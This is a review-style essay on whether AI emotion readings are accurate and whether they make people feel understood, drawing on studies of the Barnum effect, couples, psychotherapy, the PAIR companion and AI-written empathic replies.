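Hiding how a system works can also make it look smarter than it is. In Springer and Whittaker's follow-up, 74 people tried both displays, and half preferred the gauge alone. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred it said they chose it because it took the whole context of their writing into account, but both displays used the same list of weighted words and neither considered context.

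Sometimes users object to a part of the model that is right. The regression treated the word "I" as slightly negative, which puzzled several students, who thought it should be neutral. Springer and Whittaker point out that other research has linked frequent use of "I" and similar pronouns to depression and low mood. The students were judging whether the highlighting made sense to them, which isn't quite the same as judging whether it helped predict how people feel.

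### The Barnum effect

Users of the E-meter could compare the needle with the paragraph they had written, but many readings are sentences, and some sentences are true of nearly everyone. "You seem to be carrying more than you let on" would fit someone whose mother has a scan tomorrow, but it would also fit most people who open a journaling app late at night.

People tend to accept generic personality statements as specific to them, which psychologists call the Barnum effect, or the personal validation effect. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024) traces the research back to a 1949 study by Forer, in which participants rated generic statements as highly accurate, believing the statements had been written for them. Later studies found that people prefer a description they are told is about them to one presented as general, even when the text is identical. People also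 judge favourable descriptions to be truer and their source to be more skilful.

Lee tested the same tendency with predictions that supposedly came from AI. The 238 participants gave their date, hour and place of birth, took a short personality test and played ten rounds of an investment game with $10,000 of pretend money. Each then received three predictions about their future investing, one attributed to astrology, one to their personality and one to an AI's analysis. Lee and her collaborators had prepared the predictions in advance, and nothing participants did affected them. Half the participants read that they were rational investors who would earn above-average returns, and the other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse than average.

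These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, combining all three sources:

| Quality rated | Flattering prediction | Unflattering prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 4.89 | 3.70 |
| Personalisation | 5.18 | 3.70 |
| Reliability | 4.07 | 3.32 |
| Usefulness | 4.34 | 3.61 |

The largest difference was in how personal the prediction seemed. Users who say an app's comment was "really about me" may therefore be responding partly to its kindness. An app that describes its users as brave, thoughtful or understandably tired would probably get better accuracy ratings than one that describes them as jealous, even if both were right equally often.

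The supposed source of the predictions also affected their ratings. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the same experiment, reports that participants rated the astrological predictions 0.66 points less valid than the AI ones, with no clear difference between the AI and personality predictions. The predictions were almost the same text with a different introduction, so AI's higher ratings compared with astrology came from the label and the introduction.

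People who were more interested in their own investment behaviour also gave the AI predictions higher validity ratings, which rose by 0.27 for each extra point of interest, on a five-point scale. If the same is true of feelings, people who install an app to learn about their emotions will rate it generously. People who thought more analytically didn't believe the predictions significantly less, so a developer can't assume that careful users will recognise a generic reading.

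Lee and colleagues also found that people who believed the astrological predictions tended to believe the AI ones, and they describe belief in AI as a kind of "rational superstition". The data can be explained without this. Each participant read nearly the same claim three times, so anyone who thought it was true of them had reason to agree every time, whatever they thought of astrology. Some people also rate everything highly.

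The experiment has other limits as a guide to emotion reading. Its predictions were about investing, and participants couldn't check them because they concerned the future. The flattering version may also have been roughly true of many people, and no group received a real, personal prediction for comparison. The unflattering predictions scored slightly below the midpoint of 4, so participants didn't accept everything. The Barnum effect has limits elsewhere too. Lee cites an experiment in which people rated personalised film recommendations no better than impersonal ones.

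Even so, a wellbeing app meets most of the conditions that seem to produce the effect. The user has supplied personal material, expects a personal answer and usually gets a sympathetic one. A language model can also repeat details from the entry, which makes a vague reading look specific. "With your mum's scan tomorrow, it makes sense that things feel heavy" mentions the scan, but "heavy" could mean fear, sadness or exhaustion. The user may well call the whole sentence accurate because part of it repeats their own words.

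### Readings that change the self-report

People are often unsure what they feel, and a confident statement from a machine may help them decide. The discussion so far has not accounted for this, because it assumed that the user already has a definite feeling, which a reading gets right or wrong.

In *On Being Told How We Feel*, Hollis, Pekurovsky and colleagues (2018) used a skin sensor to measure electrodermal activity, the small changes in how well skin conducts electricity as a person sweats. The signal rises with both pleasant and unpleasant arousal, so it leaves room for interpretation. The researchers compared three ways of presenting it to a total of 64 people: as a sign of being "alert and engaged", as a sign of being "stressed", or with no interpretation. The presentation significantly influenced the emotions people reported.

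Participants described testing the system, as the E-meter's users had, but still deferred to it. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the sensor had information about their emotions that they lacked. One participant, whom Springer and Whittaker quote, expected that such a device "could tell me about an emotion I don't know that I am feeling". In a separate survey of 188 people, many expected automatic tracking to measure their emotions objectively.

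The label "stressed" might have made some people more stressed, led others to reinterpret a feeling that stayed the same, and prompted others to give the answer they thought was expected. Springer and colleagues cite an experiment in which false feedback about stress changed how stressful people found a difficult task, which points towards the first explanation. In all three cases, the self-report moves towards the reading, so the reading looks more accurate than it was.

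People may defer less to a reading of their text than to a sensor, because a sensor can measure things they can't see, such as skin conductance, whereas a journaling app works from words they chose. But *Can an algorithm know the "real you"?* (2015) suggests that people also defer to conclusions drawn from their own writing. For that study, Warshaw, Matthews and colleagues built KnowMe, a program that inferred people's personality and values from their social media posts. According to Good Times' *You Are What You Post*, 18 volunteers from a business in the San Francisco Bay Area saw profiles based on their Facebook posts or tweets and then gave interviews.

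Springer and colleagues report that KnowMe's users were quick to accept its judgement over their own. One said, "At the end of the day, that's who the system says I am." Users could correct the profile, but hesitated even when they disagreed with it or found it unflattering. This was a small interview study about personality, which people may find harder to judge than a mood, so it can't establish how common such deference is with emotions. Still, it casts doubt on counting every reading that users leave unedited as correct, which would be a tempting measure for an app with an "edit" button.

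### Why the self-report has to come first

If seeing a reading can make users' self-reports more similar to it, researchers need to collect the self-reports before they show the reading. Suppose an app names one emotion for each of 100 users, and 40 of them had already chosen the same word. If researchers ask users before showing the reading, they find 40% agreement. If they ask afterwards, and 15 of the other 60 users adopt the app's word, agreement rises to 55%, although the app is no better at reading emotion.

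In general, if *a* is the true rate of agreement and *s* is the share of mismatched users who switch to the app's answer, the late measurement gives:

apparent agreement = a + s × (1 − a)

The error, s × (1 − a), is largest when the system is worst. With the same quarter of users switching, a system that is right 80% of the time rises by only 5 points, to 85%, while one that is right 20% of the time rises by 20 points, to 40%. Asking late therefore makes bad systems look better and also narrows the difference between bad systems and good ones. (If users are less willing to adopt a reading that is badly wrong, as the gauge-only results suggest, the bonus for bad systems will be smaller.)

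It is probably best to ask people how they feel after they finish writing and before they see a reading. Asking before they write could change what they write, and their feelings may change as they write. A live display like the E-meter's rules this out because it shows a reading while the person is still writing. Of the 41 people who used the working version, 17 said they had changed their writing to influence the gauge. This had no clear effect on their accuracy ratings, but it means that some readings were partly based on text that the gauge had influenced.

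A user's later answer may be more accurate than the first. Someone who first reports being "fine", reads "you seem frightened" and then says "yes, actually, I am" may have learned something true, as happens between people. But they may also have merely gone along with the suggestion, and we can't determine which from the later answer alone.

An experiment can help to show whether the app's label influences what people say they feel. Researchers could recruit people who all reported being "fine", then show a randomly chosen half the label "frightened" and the other half "disappointed". If each half then tends to report the feeling it was shown, the app is supplying the feeling, or at least the word for it. If most people in both halves say they are frightened, something other than the app's word changed their answers. Hollis and colleagues made a similar comparison between "stressed" and "alert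 and engaged", and the answers shifted with the label.

Asking users to name their emotion before they see the reading also has a drawback, because naming an emotion may change it slightly or make the user judge the reading more strictly. Researchers can check for this by asking only a random half of users and comparing the two halves' accuracy ratings. They can also repeat the question after the reading, as long as they judge accuracy by the first answer only and treat any change in the answer as a measure of the reading's influence.

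### A stranger's reading as a control

Collecting self-reports before users see a reading keeps the reading from biasing measured accuracy, but perceived accuracy still needs a baseline. The E-meter pilot and Lee's experiment show that people give fairly good ratings to output that doesn't depend on them, so a rating means little unless researchers also know how users would rate an irrelevant reading.

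One way to find out what an accuracy rating shows is to have users also rate a reading of somebody else's text. Suppose 100 people each write a journal entry and an app produces one short reading of each. Each user then rates two readings in random order, one of their own entry and one of a stranger's, but believes both are about their own. The researcher assigns the readings so that each is rated once by its writer and once by a stranger.

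If users rate their own reading 5.4 out of 7 on average and a stranger's 4.9, only the 0.5-point difference reflects what they wrote, because the stranger's reading took no account of their text. The rest comes from other influences on ratings, such as politeness, faith in AI, sympathetic wording and moods that many people share. Both averages use the same 100 readings, so the difference can't come from one set being more flattering or vaguer than the other. This matters because flattery alone raised validity ratings by 1.19 points in Lee's experiment, more than twice the difference here.

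The calculation resembles the correction for chance in Cohen's kappa, and it needs enough users to give a precise estimate. If the difference between a user's two ratings has a standard deviation of 2, the standard error with 100 users is 2/√100, or 0.2, and the 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. With 12 users, as in the E-meter pilot, it would run from about −0.8 to 1.8, and the researcher couldn't tell whether the text had affected the ratings.

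A small difference can have several causes. The readings may be wrong, they may be so vague that they suit anyone, or the users may all feel much the same. For example, if most entries describe a bad day at work, "tired and frustrated" will be true of many strangers too. Researchers can address this last possibility by also analyzing separately the users whose two readings named different emotions.

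The control works best for labels and short sentences, because a full reply to a stranger's message about a scan would puzzle a user who had written about a landlord. For full replies, the researcher can keep the user's own message and change only the emotion that the software passes to the text generator, so that the same person sees, for example, one reply written for fear and another for disappointment. In both cases, participants don't know what they are rating, so the researcher has to explain the deception afterwards and make sure that no reading reveals a stranger's secrets.

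If users report their emotions beforehand, the same study can also test directly whether they recognise a correct reading. The researcher compares users' ratings of their own readings that match the earlier self-report with their ratings of those that don't. If the matches average 5.9 and the misses 4.2, users are good at telling them apart, and the app's developer can learn something from ratings alone. If the averages are 5.5 and 5.3, users are calling the readings accurate whether or not they match the self-report.

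## Does an accurate reading make a person feel understood?

An accurate reading doesn't reliably make a person feel understood. Studies of couples, therapists and one AI companion have found little or no link between how accurately a listener reads someone's feelings and how well understood that person feels. But the person often never learned exactly what the listener had inferred, so most of this research can't show what happens when a listener voices a badly wrong reading.

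### Perceived responsiveness

Psychologists who study close relationships usually measure the feeling of being understood as part of *perceived responsiveness*. A speaker tells a listener something personal, then judges the listener's response. *Responsiveness in romantic partners' interactions* (2023) defines perceived responsiveness as how far the speaker believes that the listener grasped what they think, want and need, accepted their point of view as valid and cared about their well-being. *Lightening the Load* (Visserman, 2021) describes the caring part as warmth, concern and a willingness to attend to the other person's needs. *Feeling heard*, a paper on defining that term, notes that research on intimate relationships has mostly studied feeling heard through perceived responsiveness.

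Replying "You don't have to be fine tonight" to someone whose mum has a scan tomorrow offers validation and care without naming an emotion. Understanding the writer also involves more than recognizing their emotion, since they may want someone to grasp why this scan matters, or that they don't want advice.

Empathic accuracy, by contrast, describes the listener's performance. Researchers compare what the listener says the other person was thinking or feeling with what that person reports. A listener can score well without saying anything to the other person, who may not know they were read correctly.

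### Couples in an argument

In *I think you understand me*, Hinnekens studied 152 couples, measuring both how accurately partners read each other and how understood they felt. Each couple spent 11 minutes on camera discussing a real source of conflict. Right afterwards, each partner answered five questions about how well the other had understood them, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then watched the video separately. It paused every 90 seconds so they could type what they had been thinking and feeling at that moment and what they believed their partner had been thinking and feeling.

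Four judges compared each guess with what the partner had written. They gave 0 points for different content, 1 for similar content and 2 for essentially the same content. The accuracy score is the percentage of available points a person earned, so someone who earned 10 of the 28 possible points on 14 guesses would score 36%.

Neither men nor women with more accurate partners felt significantly better understood. Feeling understood was associated with a better relationship, as measured by a 32-item questionnaire on agreement, satisfaction, closeness and affection, but accuracy was not. The couples had filled in that questionnaire before the argument, however, so people in happy relationships may have assumed that their partner understood them. Hinnekens similarly suggests that partners judge a conversation by their general feeling about the relationship and notice the nods and words of acknowledgement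 that fit it.

This is weaker evidence against a link than it sounds. The analysis scored accuracy separately for positive, neutral and negative thoughts and feelings, and an 11-minute video has only about seven pauses, so each score is based on only a few guesses. With so few guesses, chance affects the scores enough that it can hide a real link. The couples were also mostly satisfied with their relationships, so probably few of them felt badly misunderstood.

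An accurate guess about a partner's feelings can't make them feel understood if the guesser never expresses it, and some accurate guesses are expressed as insults. Lauren Winczewski and two other psychologists expected accuracy to make listeners more responsive only when the listeners also felt compassion. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Responsive Partners Show Two Kinds of Empathy*, listeners who knew what their partner felt but lacked compassion tended to be less supportive.

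The direction of an error may matter too. Simply Psychology's *Couples' Emotional Accuracy is a Dance of Truth and Bias* describes a study in which people felt more understood and cared for when their partner overestimated their anger or sadness. With joy and love, they felt more understood when their partner underestimated the emotion than when their partner overestimated it. A listener who takes a complaint more seriously than the speaker does may seem caring. If so, mean absolute error, which treats high and low guesses alike, doesn't capture part of what makes people feel understood.

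### Therapists and their clients

Research on psychotherapy covers many more people, although most of it asks whether clients improved, which is a different question from whether they felt understood. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011), in *Empathy*, pooled the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis of 59 samples with 3,599 clients. Overall, therapist empathy correlated at 0.31 with how well therapy went, but the figure depended on how researchers had measured empathy:

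| Measure of empathy | Correlation with outcome | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Client's rating of the therapist | 0.32 | 38 |
| Observer's rating of the therapist | 0.25 | 27 |
| Therapist's rating of themselves | 0.20 | 11 |
| Empathic accuracy | 0.08 | 5 |

Squaring the correlations shows that clients' ratings account for about 10% of the variation in outcome, and accuracy for about 0.6%. Clients' ratings predicted outcome significantly better than accuracy did. The correlation of 0.08 for accuracy was not significantly different from zero, but it is based on only five effects.

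*Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) updated the analysis with 82 samples and 6,138 clients. The overall correlation between empathy and outcome was 0.28, and ratings by clients, observers and therapists again predicted outcome better than accuracy did. In advice to therapists quoted by Mad in America, Elliott and colleagues write that there is "no evidence" that accurately predicting clients' views of their problems is effective. The lack of evidence is partly due to how few researchers have studied the question.

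In the studies behind the 0.08, researchers usually measured accuracy by asking the therapist to fill in a personality scale or a list of symptoms as they thought the client would, then comparing the therapist's answers with the client's. A therapist could correctly predict that a client will tick "I worry a lot" and still fail to notice that the client is frightened right now. Elliott and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether moment-by-moment accuracy, measured from recordings as in the couples study, predicts the outcome of therapy. The 0.08 is therefore a poor guide to the value of reading the emotion in a single message.

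The correlation of 0.32 between empathy and outcome could also be inflated. In many studies the client may have rated both, so a general liking for the therapist could raise both ratings. If liking correlated at 0.57 with each, it would by itself produce a correlation of 0.57 × 0.57, or about 0.32, between them. Clients do find it hard to separate empathy from liking. The 2011 review cites earlier work in which ratings of a therapist's empathy correlated at 0.53 with ratings of the therapist's positive regard for the client. Clients who are getting better for other reasons may also view their therapist more favorably.

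Liking probably isn't the whole explanation, because observers' ratings also predicted outcome, at 0.25, and observers don't share the client's gratitude. But the gap between 0.32 and 0.08 may be partly due to who gave the ratings.

Elliott and colleagues cite only one study on the direct link between accuracy and feeling understood. In that study, Kurtz and Grummon (1972) found low correlations between measures of therapists' accuracy and clients' ratings of the therapists' empathy.

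Two newer studies measured something closer to emotion recognition, and in both, accuracy seemed to matter. *Is Empathic Accuracy Enough?* (2023) reports on 81 clients and 50 therapists. After every session, clients rated the emotions they had felt and the quality of the session, while therapists rated what they thought the client had felt. Clients rated sessions higher when the therapist had read their negative emotions more accurately, but accuracy about positive emotions made no such difference. The link also depended on how often the therapist used exploratory interventions, which invite clients to examine their experience. The study's conclusion is that accuracy helps more when therapists use these interventions more often.

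*Therapists' Empathic Accuracy Toward Their Clients' Emotions* (Atzil-Slonim, Bar-Kalifa and colleagues, 2019) is a similar study of 93 clients and 62 therapists. Clients reported more symptoms before the next session when their therapist had misjudged their positive emotions. Therapists tended to underestimate clients' positive emotions and overestimate their negative ones.

These results are a good reason not to conclude from the 0.08 that accuracy is useless, but they don't show that accuracy caused the better sessions. Clients who talk openly about their feelings are probably easier to read, and may get more out of a session whatever the therapist infers. Neither study confirms the other's specific finding, because one found the link for negative emotions and the other for positive ones, with different outcomes. A client can also rate a session highly because it was useful, without having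 felt especially understood.

### Saying the feeling back

Therapists often show that they have understood a client with an empathic reflection, which may paraphrase the client's words or guess at something the client hasn't quite said. A chatbot that replies "that sounds frightening" does much the same. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, combined 43 samples with 2,710 clients and found almost no link between therapists' use of reflections and any benefit to the client, with an average correlation of about 0.02. The correlation was just as close to zero for what the client did next in the session, ratings after the session and the results of the whole therapy. Ambitious reflections, which add a guess about the client's meaning, did no better than simple ones.

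The studies in this review counted reflections without judging their quality, so the effects of helpful and clumsy ones could have cancelled out, leaving an average near zero. Elliott and colleagues also lowered the average slightly by entering a correlation of zero whenever a study reported only that a result was not significant. The review is therefore evidence against routinely reflecting feelings, but it does not show whether an accurate, well-timed reflection helps.

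Transcripts show more clearly what can go wrong. In one session, a therapist guessed at the reasons for the feelings of failure of a client the researchers call Paula. She fell silent, sighed, waited almost nine seconds and said "no". Near the end of the same therapy, Paula said she had become more assertive and was worried about overdoing it. The therapist summed this up as finding a healthy balance between standing up for herself and being too aggressive, and Paula agreed before the therapist had finished speaking.

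Elliott and colleagues advise therapists to be more tentative the further a reflection goes beyond what the client has said, and to treat lukewarm agreement as a sign that they have missed the point. A text-based system could follow the first piece of advice fairly easily. The second is harder because the system can't hear a sigh and may not be able to tell whether a silent user is doubtful or has stepped away.

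### The PAIR field study

The most direct test with an AI system comes from Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*. They built a companion, also called PAIR, which 19 adults in the United States used for 14 days. The participants completed 1,093 sessions, or about 58 each, and the median session lasted under three minutes.

In each session, the user described something that had happened. Users typed about 80% of the descriptions, and the browser transcribed the rest from speech, so the system always worked from words alone. The AI model Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the user's valence, arousal and dominance, following instructions to reason about how the user had appraised the event. Meanwhile, the user rated the same three things on scales from 1 to 9. Users never saw the estimates, so they could not influence the self-reports.

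PAIR then asked about the situation, acknowledged the emotion and suggested something to try. After this conversation, users rated their emotions again and rated, from 1 to 7, how well PAIR had understood them. If they chose 4 or less, the app asked them to correct it.

The table below shows how closely the estimates matched users' first self-reports. The last column gives Cohen's kappa after sorting every score into low (1 to 5) or high (6 to 9).

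| Scale | Mean absolute error | Correlation | Kappa, low or high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 1.20 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Dominance | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Arousal | 1.65 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The valence result is fairly good. An earlier version of Mohammad's word list had an error of 1.68 on the same descriptions, and Claude Opus 4.8 without the appraisal instructions had an error of 1.33. But unlike a stranger, the system could draw on an interview with the user, an example event they had rated and a short memory of earlier sessions. The correlations also pool all sessions, so they combine between-user and within-user agreement.

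PAIR estimated arousal poorly, and users noticed. Eight of the 19 described cases where it identified the right type of feeling but misjudged its strength. One said it had taken her emotions as "way too extreme", which suggests that overestimating a negative feeling doesn't always come across as caring.

Users nevertheless felt fairly well understood. Their ratings averaged 5.45 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 0.81, and had little to do with the size of PAIR's errors. Quan and colleagues measured the relationship with Spearman's rank correlation, which works like Pearson's but uses the order of the scores instead of their values. If smaller errors made people feel better understood, the correlations would be negative. The 95% intervals were:

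| Error in | Interval for the correlation with felt understanding |
|---|---|
| Valence | −0.165 to 0.150 |
| Arousal | −0.076 to 0.134 |
| Dominance | −0.052 to 0.256 |

All three intervals include zero, and even their lower ends are weak correlations. For dominance, most of the interval lies in the unexpected direction, with larger errors going with feeling better understood.

In interviews, users explained what had made them feel understood. Fourteen valued PAIR's clarifying and follow-up questions, and one felt it had a good grasp of things after "going back and forth three, four times". Another couldn't name her emotion and appreciated that PAIR identified "what was responsible" for it. Users also believed PAIR was getting to know them and rated its learning over time at 5.37 out of 7, but its valence errors did not shrink significantly over the two weeks.

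### What a near-zero correlation can hide

PAIR doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant to users, partly because the ratings left little variation for accuracy to explain. They averaged 5.45 with a standard deviation of 0.81, so most were probably 5 or 6. If the true correlation were −0.30 in a more varied group of users, and the ratings in this study were only half as spread out, the standard formula for a restricted range would give a correlation of about −0.16, which is just inside the interval for valence. Five of the 24 people who joined the study also dropped out, and anyone who felt badly misunderstood had a good reason to leave.

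The 1,093 sessions also came from only 19 people, all aged between 18 and 33 and most of them very familiar with AI. Quan and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole participants when they calculated the intervals, but intervals based on so few people can still be too narrow. Differences between users could also hide a link. If a generous rater writes cryptic messages and a harsh one writes clear ones, the pooled correlation may be zero even though each of them feels better understood when PAIR reads them correctly. Comparing sessions within each user would show whether this happened.

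An error in PAIR's estimate also doesn't always make its reply wrong. If a user rates their valence at 3 and PAIR estimates 4.2, the error equals the average of 1.2, but "that sounds like a rough afternoon" could be the right reply to either number. The initial estimate was also only a starting point, because PAIR asked questions before it offered advice, and users rated its understanding after answering them. PAIR also produced emotion words, and a wrong word is more likely than a wrong number to show up in a reply, but Quan and colleagues did not report how often those words matched the users' own.

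Accuracy could matter a great deal in a few sessions and hardly at all in the rest. Users may not care whether a reading is half a point or a point and a half off, yet care very much if PAIR congratulates them on a redundancy. A rank correlation across all sessions would barely register this. Suppose that a share *p* of sessions has both the largest errors and the lowest understanding ratings, and that the size of the error makes no difference in the other sessions. Ignoring ties, the rank correlation is:

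r = −3 × p × (1 − p)

If *p* is 5%, the correlation is about −0.14, which is also inside the interval for valence. In PAIR, 5% would be about 55 sessions, or roughly three per person over two weeks. The results are therefore compatible with gross misreadings having spoiled a few conversations for every user, though they don't show that this happened. To find out, researchers could look separately at the sessions with the largest errors, or at replies that treated a good event as a bad one.

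The sessions in which users corrected PAIR are consistent with the idea that only serious failures matter. On average, users' valence fell by 0.273 points in these sessions and rose by 0.559 points in the others. Among the twelve participants who had sessions of both kinds, the within-person difference was statistically significant (p = 0.005). Across all sessions, feeling understood correlated only weakly with improvement in valence (0.134), as one would expect if smaller failures made little difference.

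But the corrected sessions were, by design, those that users had rated 4 or lower, and a low rating could have almost any cause. Some users corrected PAIR's memory, its grasp of the situation or the kind of support it offered, and one corrected "the wrong suggestion". The direction of causation is also unclear. A user who still feels awful after the conversation may decide that PAIR didn't understand, even if its reading was right.

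PAIR also had no comparison group, so we can't tell from its average of 5.45 how much the readings contributed to feeling understood. People gave fairly good accuracy ratings to a gauge with random output, and they might also feel understood by a companion that asks sensible questions but doesn't use its emotion estimates. Researchers could test whether accuracy makes people feel understood by changing the estimate behind a reply by different amounts. If it does, the test would also show how large an error has to be before people notice.

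### One poor reply

A single reply can strongly affect how a user judges a chatbot over a whole conversation. In SENSE-7, Suh and colleagues had the employees rate single replies and then the AI's empathy in the whole conversation. Conversations with at least one poorly rated reply scored 0.66 points lower overall on a five-point scale, after adjustment for the model, the user and the topic. Without the adjustment, the gap was large, at 1.14 standard deviations.

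Some of this gap may come from the method. Users rated the individual replies after the conversation had ended, just before giving the overall rating, so general annoyance could have lowered both. Conversations with a poor reply also ran longer, averaging 11.7 turns rather than 9.5, perhaps because users kept trying to get a better answer. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are now several years old. Newer models may produce fewer irritating replies, but the way people react to a bad reply has probably changed less than the models have.

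A reply could fail even when the AI had identified the user's feeling correctly. SENSE-7 didn't compare the AI's inferences with what users felt at each turn, but the users' comments describe several kinds of failure. One user was worried about making progress on several projects, and the AI sent seven suggestions for being more productive. When the user called this "kind of overwhelming", the AI apologised for overwhelming them and sent three more. It had identified the feeling correctly, since the user had just stated it, but the user called the empathy "superficial" and said that such a conversation with a person would have felt invalidating. Another user, heartbroken about suing their sister, received a standard message saying that the AI couldn't help and recommending a professional. The user thought the recommendation was reasonable but objected to the AI opening with it, saying "that's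 not how you lead".

Accurate readings sometimes pleased people. A user struggling to support their family called the AI's description of the pressure they were under "spot on". But recalling details unrelated to emotion could please people just as much. Someone worried about their dog's behaviour had mentioned cutting its walks short. When the AI brought this up later, the user said it "made me feel heard".

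The seven ratings were also so closely correlated that they worked almost like a single scale (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.94 for the ratings of whole conversations). Users who liked a conversation tended to rate everything about it highly, including how well the AI recognised their emotions. Only 8.4% of the replies that users rated on all seven qualities were rated poor on one quality and good on another. A high score for "understands my feelings" may therefore reflect the AI's good advice or good memory.

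A system may recover from a misreading if it responds well to correction. After one PAIR user objected that it exaggerated her emotions, it described them more calmly. But nine of the 19 users said that corrections didn't last or that they had eventually stopped making them, so a fall in corrections doesn't necessarily mean that readings have improved.

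## Why do AI replies make people feel heard?

AI replies seem to make people feel heard mainly through their wording. They restate what the person said, treat the feeling as reasonable and usually sound kind. But people feel less heard when they believe a machine wrote the reply. Both effects can happen even if the AI misidentifies the emotion, and the original experiment on the subject can't show whether identifying it correctly makes people feel more heard.

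### Replies from a person or from Bing Chat

The experiment in *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) separated the effect of who wrote a reply from the effect of who participants were told wrote it. Participants each described a complicated situation they were dealing with and rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they felt happiness, sadness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust. Some then got a reply from another person, whom the researchers had asked to make them feel understood. Others got a reply from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, that was about as long as a typical human one. The researchers labelled each reply as written by a person or by Bing Chat, sometimes falsely.

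The participants rated how far the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for, and the average of these six ratings is their score for feeling heard. CJ Lee Lab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean course page that reruns the analysis on the study's public data, gives these differences for 455 people:

| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Effect of AI writing the reply | Effect of an AI label |
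|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | +0.57 | −0.68 |
| The reply was accurate | +0.69 | −0.32 |
| The responder understood me | +0.72 | −0.70 |
| Connection to the responder | +0.64 | −0.93 |

The AI label made people feel less heard, by about the same amount whether a human or an AI had written the reply. This nearly cancelled out the advantage of AI-written replies, so people who knowingly read an AI reply felt about as heard as people who knowingly read a human one. The difference was 0.08 standard deviations in favour of the human replies, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 in favour of the human replies to 0.20 in favour of the AI replies. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, take this as a sign that people can benefit from an AI's empathy even when they know its source.

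The label affects accuracy ratings, which matters for any developer who relies on them. People told that Bing Chat wrote the reply gave lower ratings, even though one of the questions was whether the reply "accurately summarizes what I said", which shouldn't depend on who wrote it. In Lee's experiment with investment predictions, a claim seemed more valid with an AI introduction than with an astrological one. An AI label may therefore raise or lower perceived accuracy, depending on what users compare it with.

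The human replies came from untrained strangers, as USC (2024) noted when it announced the results, so the AI was compared against a fairly low standard. A friend or a counsellor might have made people feel more heard. Whether a reply came from an AI or a human, and which of the two it was labelled as, together explained only about a tenth of the variation in how heard people felt.

### Better detection as an explanation

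Bing Chat and the human responders also estimated how strongly each participant had felt the six emotions. On the 221 descriptions both rated, Bing Chat was off by an average of 1.29 points per emotion and the human responders by 1.49. Bing Chat was significantly closer on happiness, sadness, fear and disgust. The difference wasn't significant for surprise, and both were off by 1.61 for anger.

Bing Chat read people's emotions more accurately, but that may not be why they felt more heard. Yin and colleagues varied who wrote the reply, and Bing Chat's replies also had a different tone, contained more reassurance and offered less advice. Any of these differences could have produced the whole effect. The emotion estimates were also separate from the replies, so a good estimate didn't necessarily affect what the recipient read.

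Two cases from the public data show that similarly accurate emotion estimates can come with very different scores for feeling heard. One participant was deciding whether to repair a truck or buy another. Bing Chat's estimates were off by 1.5 points on average, and it called the situation "very stressful" in its reply. The participant's score for feeling heard was 3.8. Another participant was looking after a partner who had been hit by a car. The estimates were off by 1.3 points, but Bing Chat called the participant "very brave and compassionate", and the score was 7, the maximum.

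Two people are too few to establish a pattern. Even a clear correlation across everyone who received an AI reply would be hard to interpret because, as with therapists' clients, when people explain their feelings well, their emotions may be easier both to identify and to respond to.

Yin and colleagues think the most likely reason is the kind of support the replies give. In a follow-up study, outside raters scored the AI replies higher than the human ones for emotional support (5.76 against 4.64) and lower for practical support (3.28 against 4.31). The researchers suggest that too much practical advice may make people feel less heard.

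The data support the first half of this explanation better than the second. The outside raters' scores for practical support had almost no correlation with how heard the recipients felt (−0.02). Their scores for emotional support did predict it, but explained only about 3% of the variation. The raters correctly judged that AI replies would make people feel more heard on average, but they could predict little about how any one recipient would react. A developer therefore can't assume that an app's users will agree with a panel's empathy scores for its replies.

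### The wording of AI replies

Much of the research on wording uses outside raters. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Replies by human writers with a background in psychology averaged 3.71 for empathy, while those by GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 scored between 4.14 and 4.20. The raters had not written the posts, so these scores measure how empathic a reply looks to an outsider.

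The researchers then marked every phrase that used one of ten "tactics", such as paraphrasing, validating a feeling, giving advice or sharing a similar experience. The three models paraphrased in 97% to 100% of their replies, validated in 90% to 96% and gave advice in 89% to 99%. They never claimed to have had a similar experience, while 17% of the human replies did. They also seldom asked questions, although PAIR's users had named its questions as a reason they felt understood.

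The models used these tactics in a fairly fixed order. Gueorguieva and colleagues turned each reply into a string of letters, one for each tactic, and searched for patterns. Their shortest pattern, in the notation that programmers use for text searches, was:

X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

X stands for the writer's own reaction, P for paraphrase, V for validation, E for encouragement, A for advice and I for information. A question mark means an item is optional, and a plus sign allows one or more items from the bracket in any order. For example, a reply to the message about the scan might read: "I'm so sorry (X). Your mum's scan is tomorrow (P), and anyone would find tonight hard (V). You're doing so well (E). Try to get some sleep (A)."

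A system can write this template reply without deciding whether the person feels fear or sadness, so the reply could easily seem accurate because of the Barnum effect, the tendency to accept general descriptions as specific to oneself.

This pattern matched about 90% of the models' replies and 61% of the human ones. A longer version, which repeats the last few steps, matched 83% to 90% of the models' replies and 40% of the human ones. The researchers had built the patterns to fit these replies, so they also tested them on replies from newer versions of the models and on 1,000 popular Reddit comments. The longer version matched 60% to 83% of the newer models' replies but only 6% of the comments, whose writers much preferred to talk about their own experiences.

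Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the template explains why people rate AI replies so highly. That is plausible, but they compared human and AI writers and did not vary the template. The human writers in the first set used two of the template's main elements almost as often as the models did, paraphrasing in 91% of their replies and giving advice in 89%, but still scored lower. Constant validation or a more polished tone could account for the difference.

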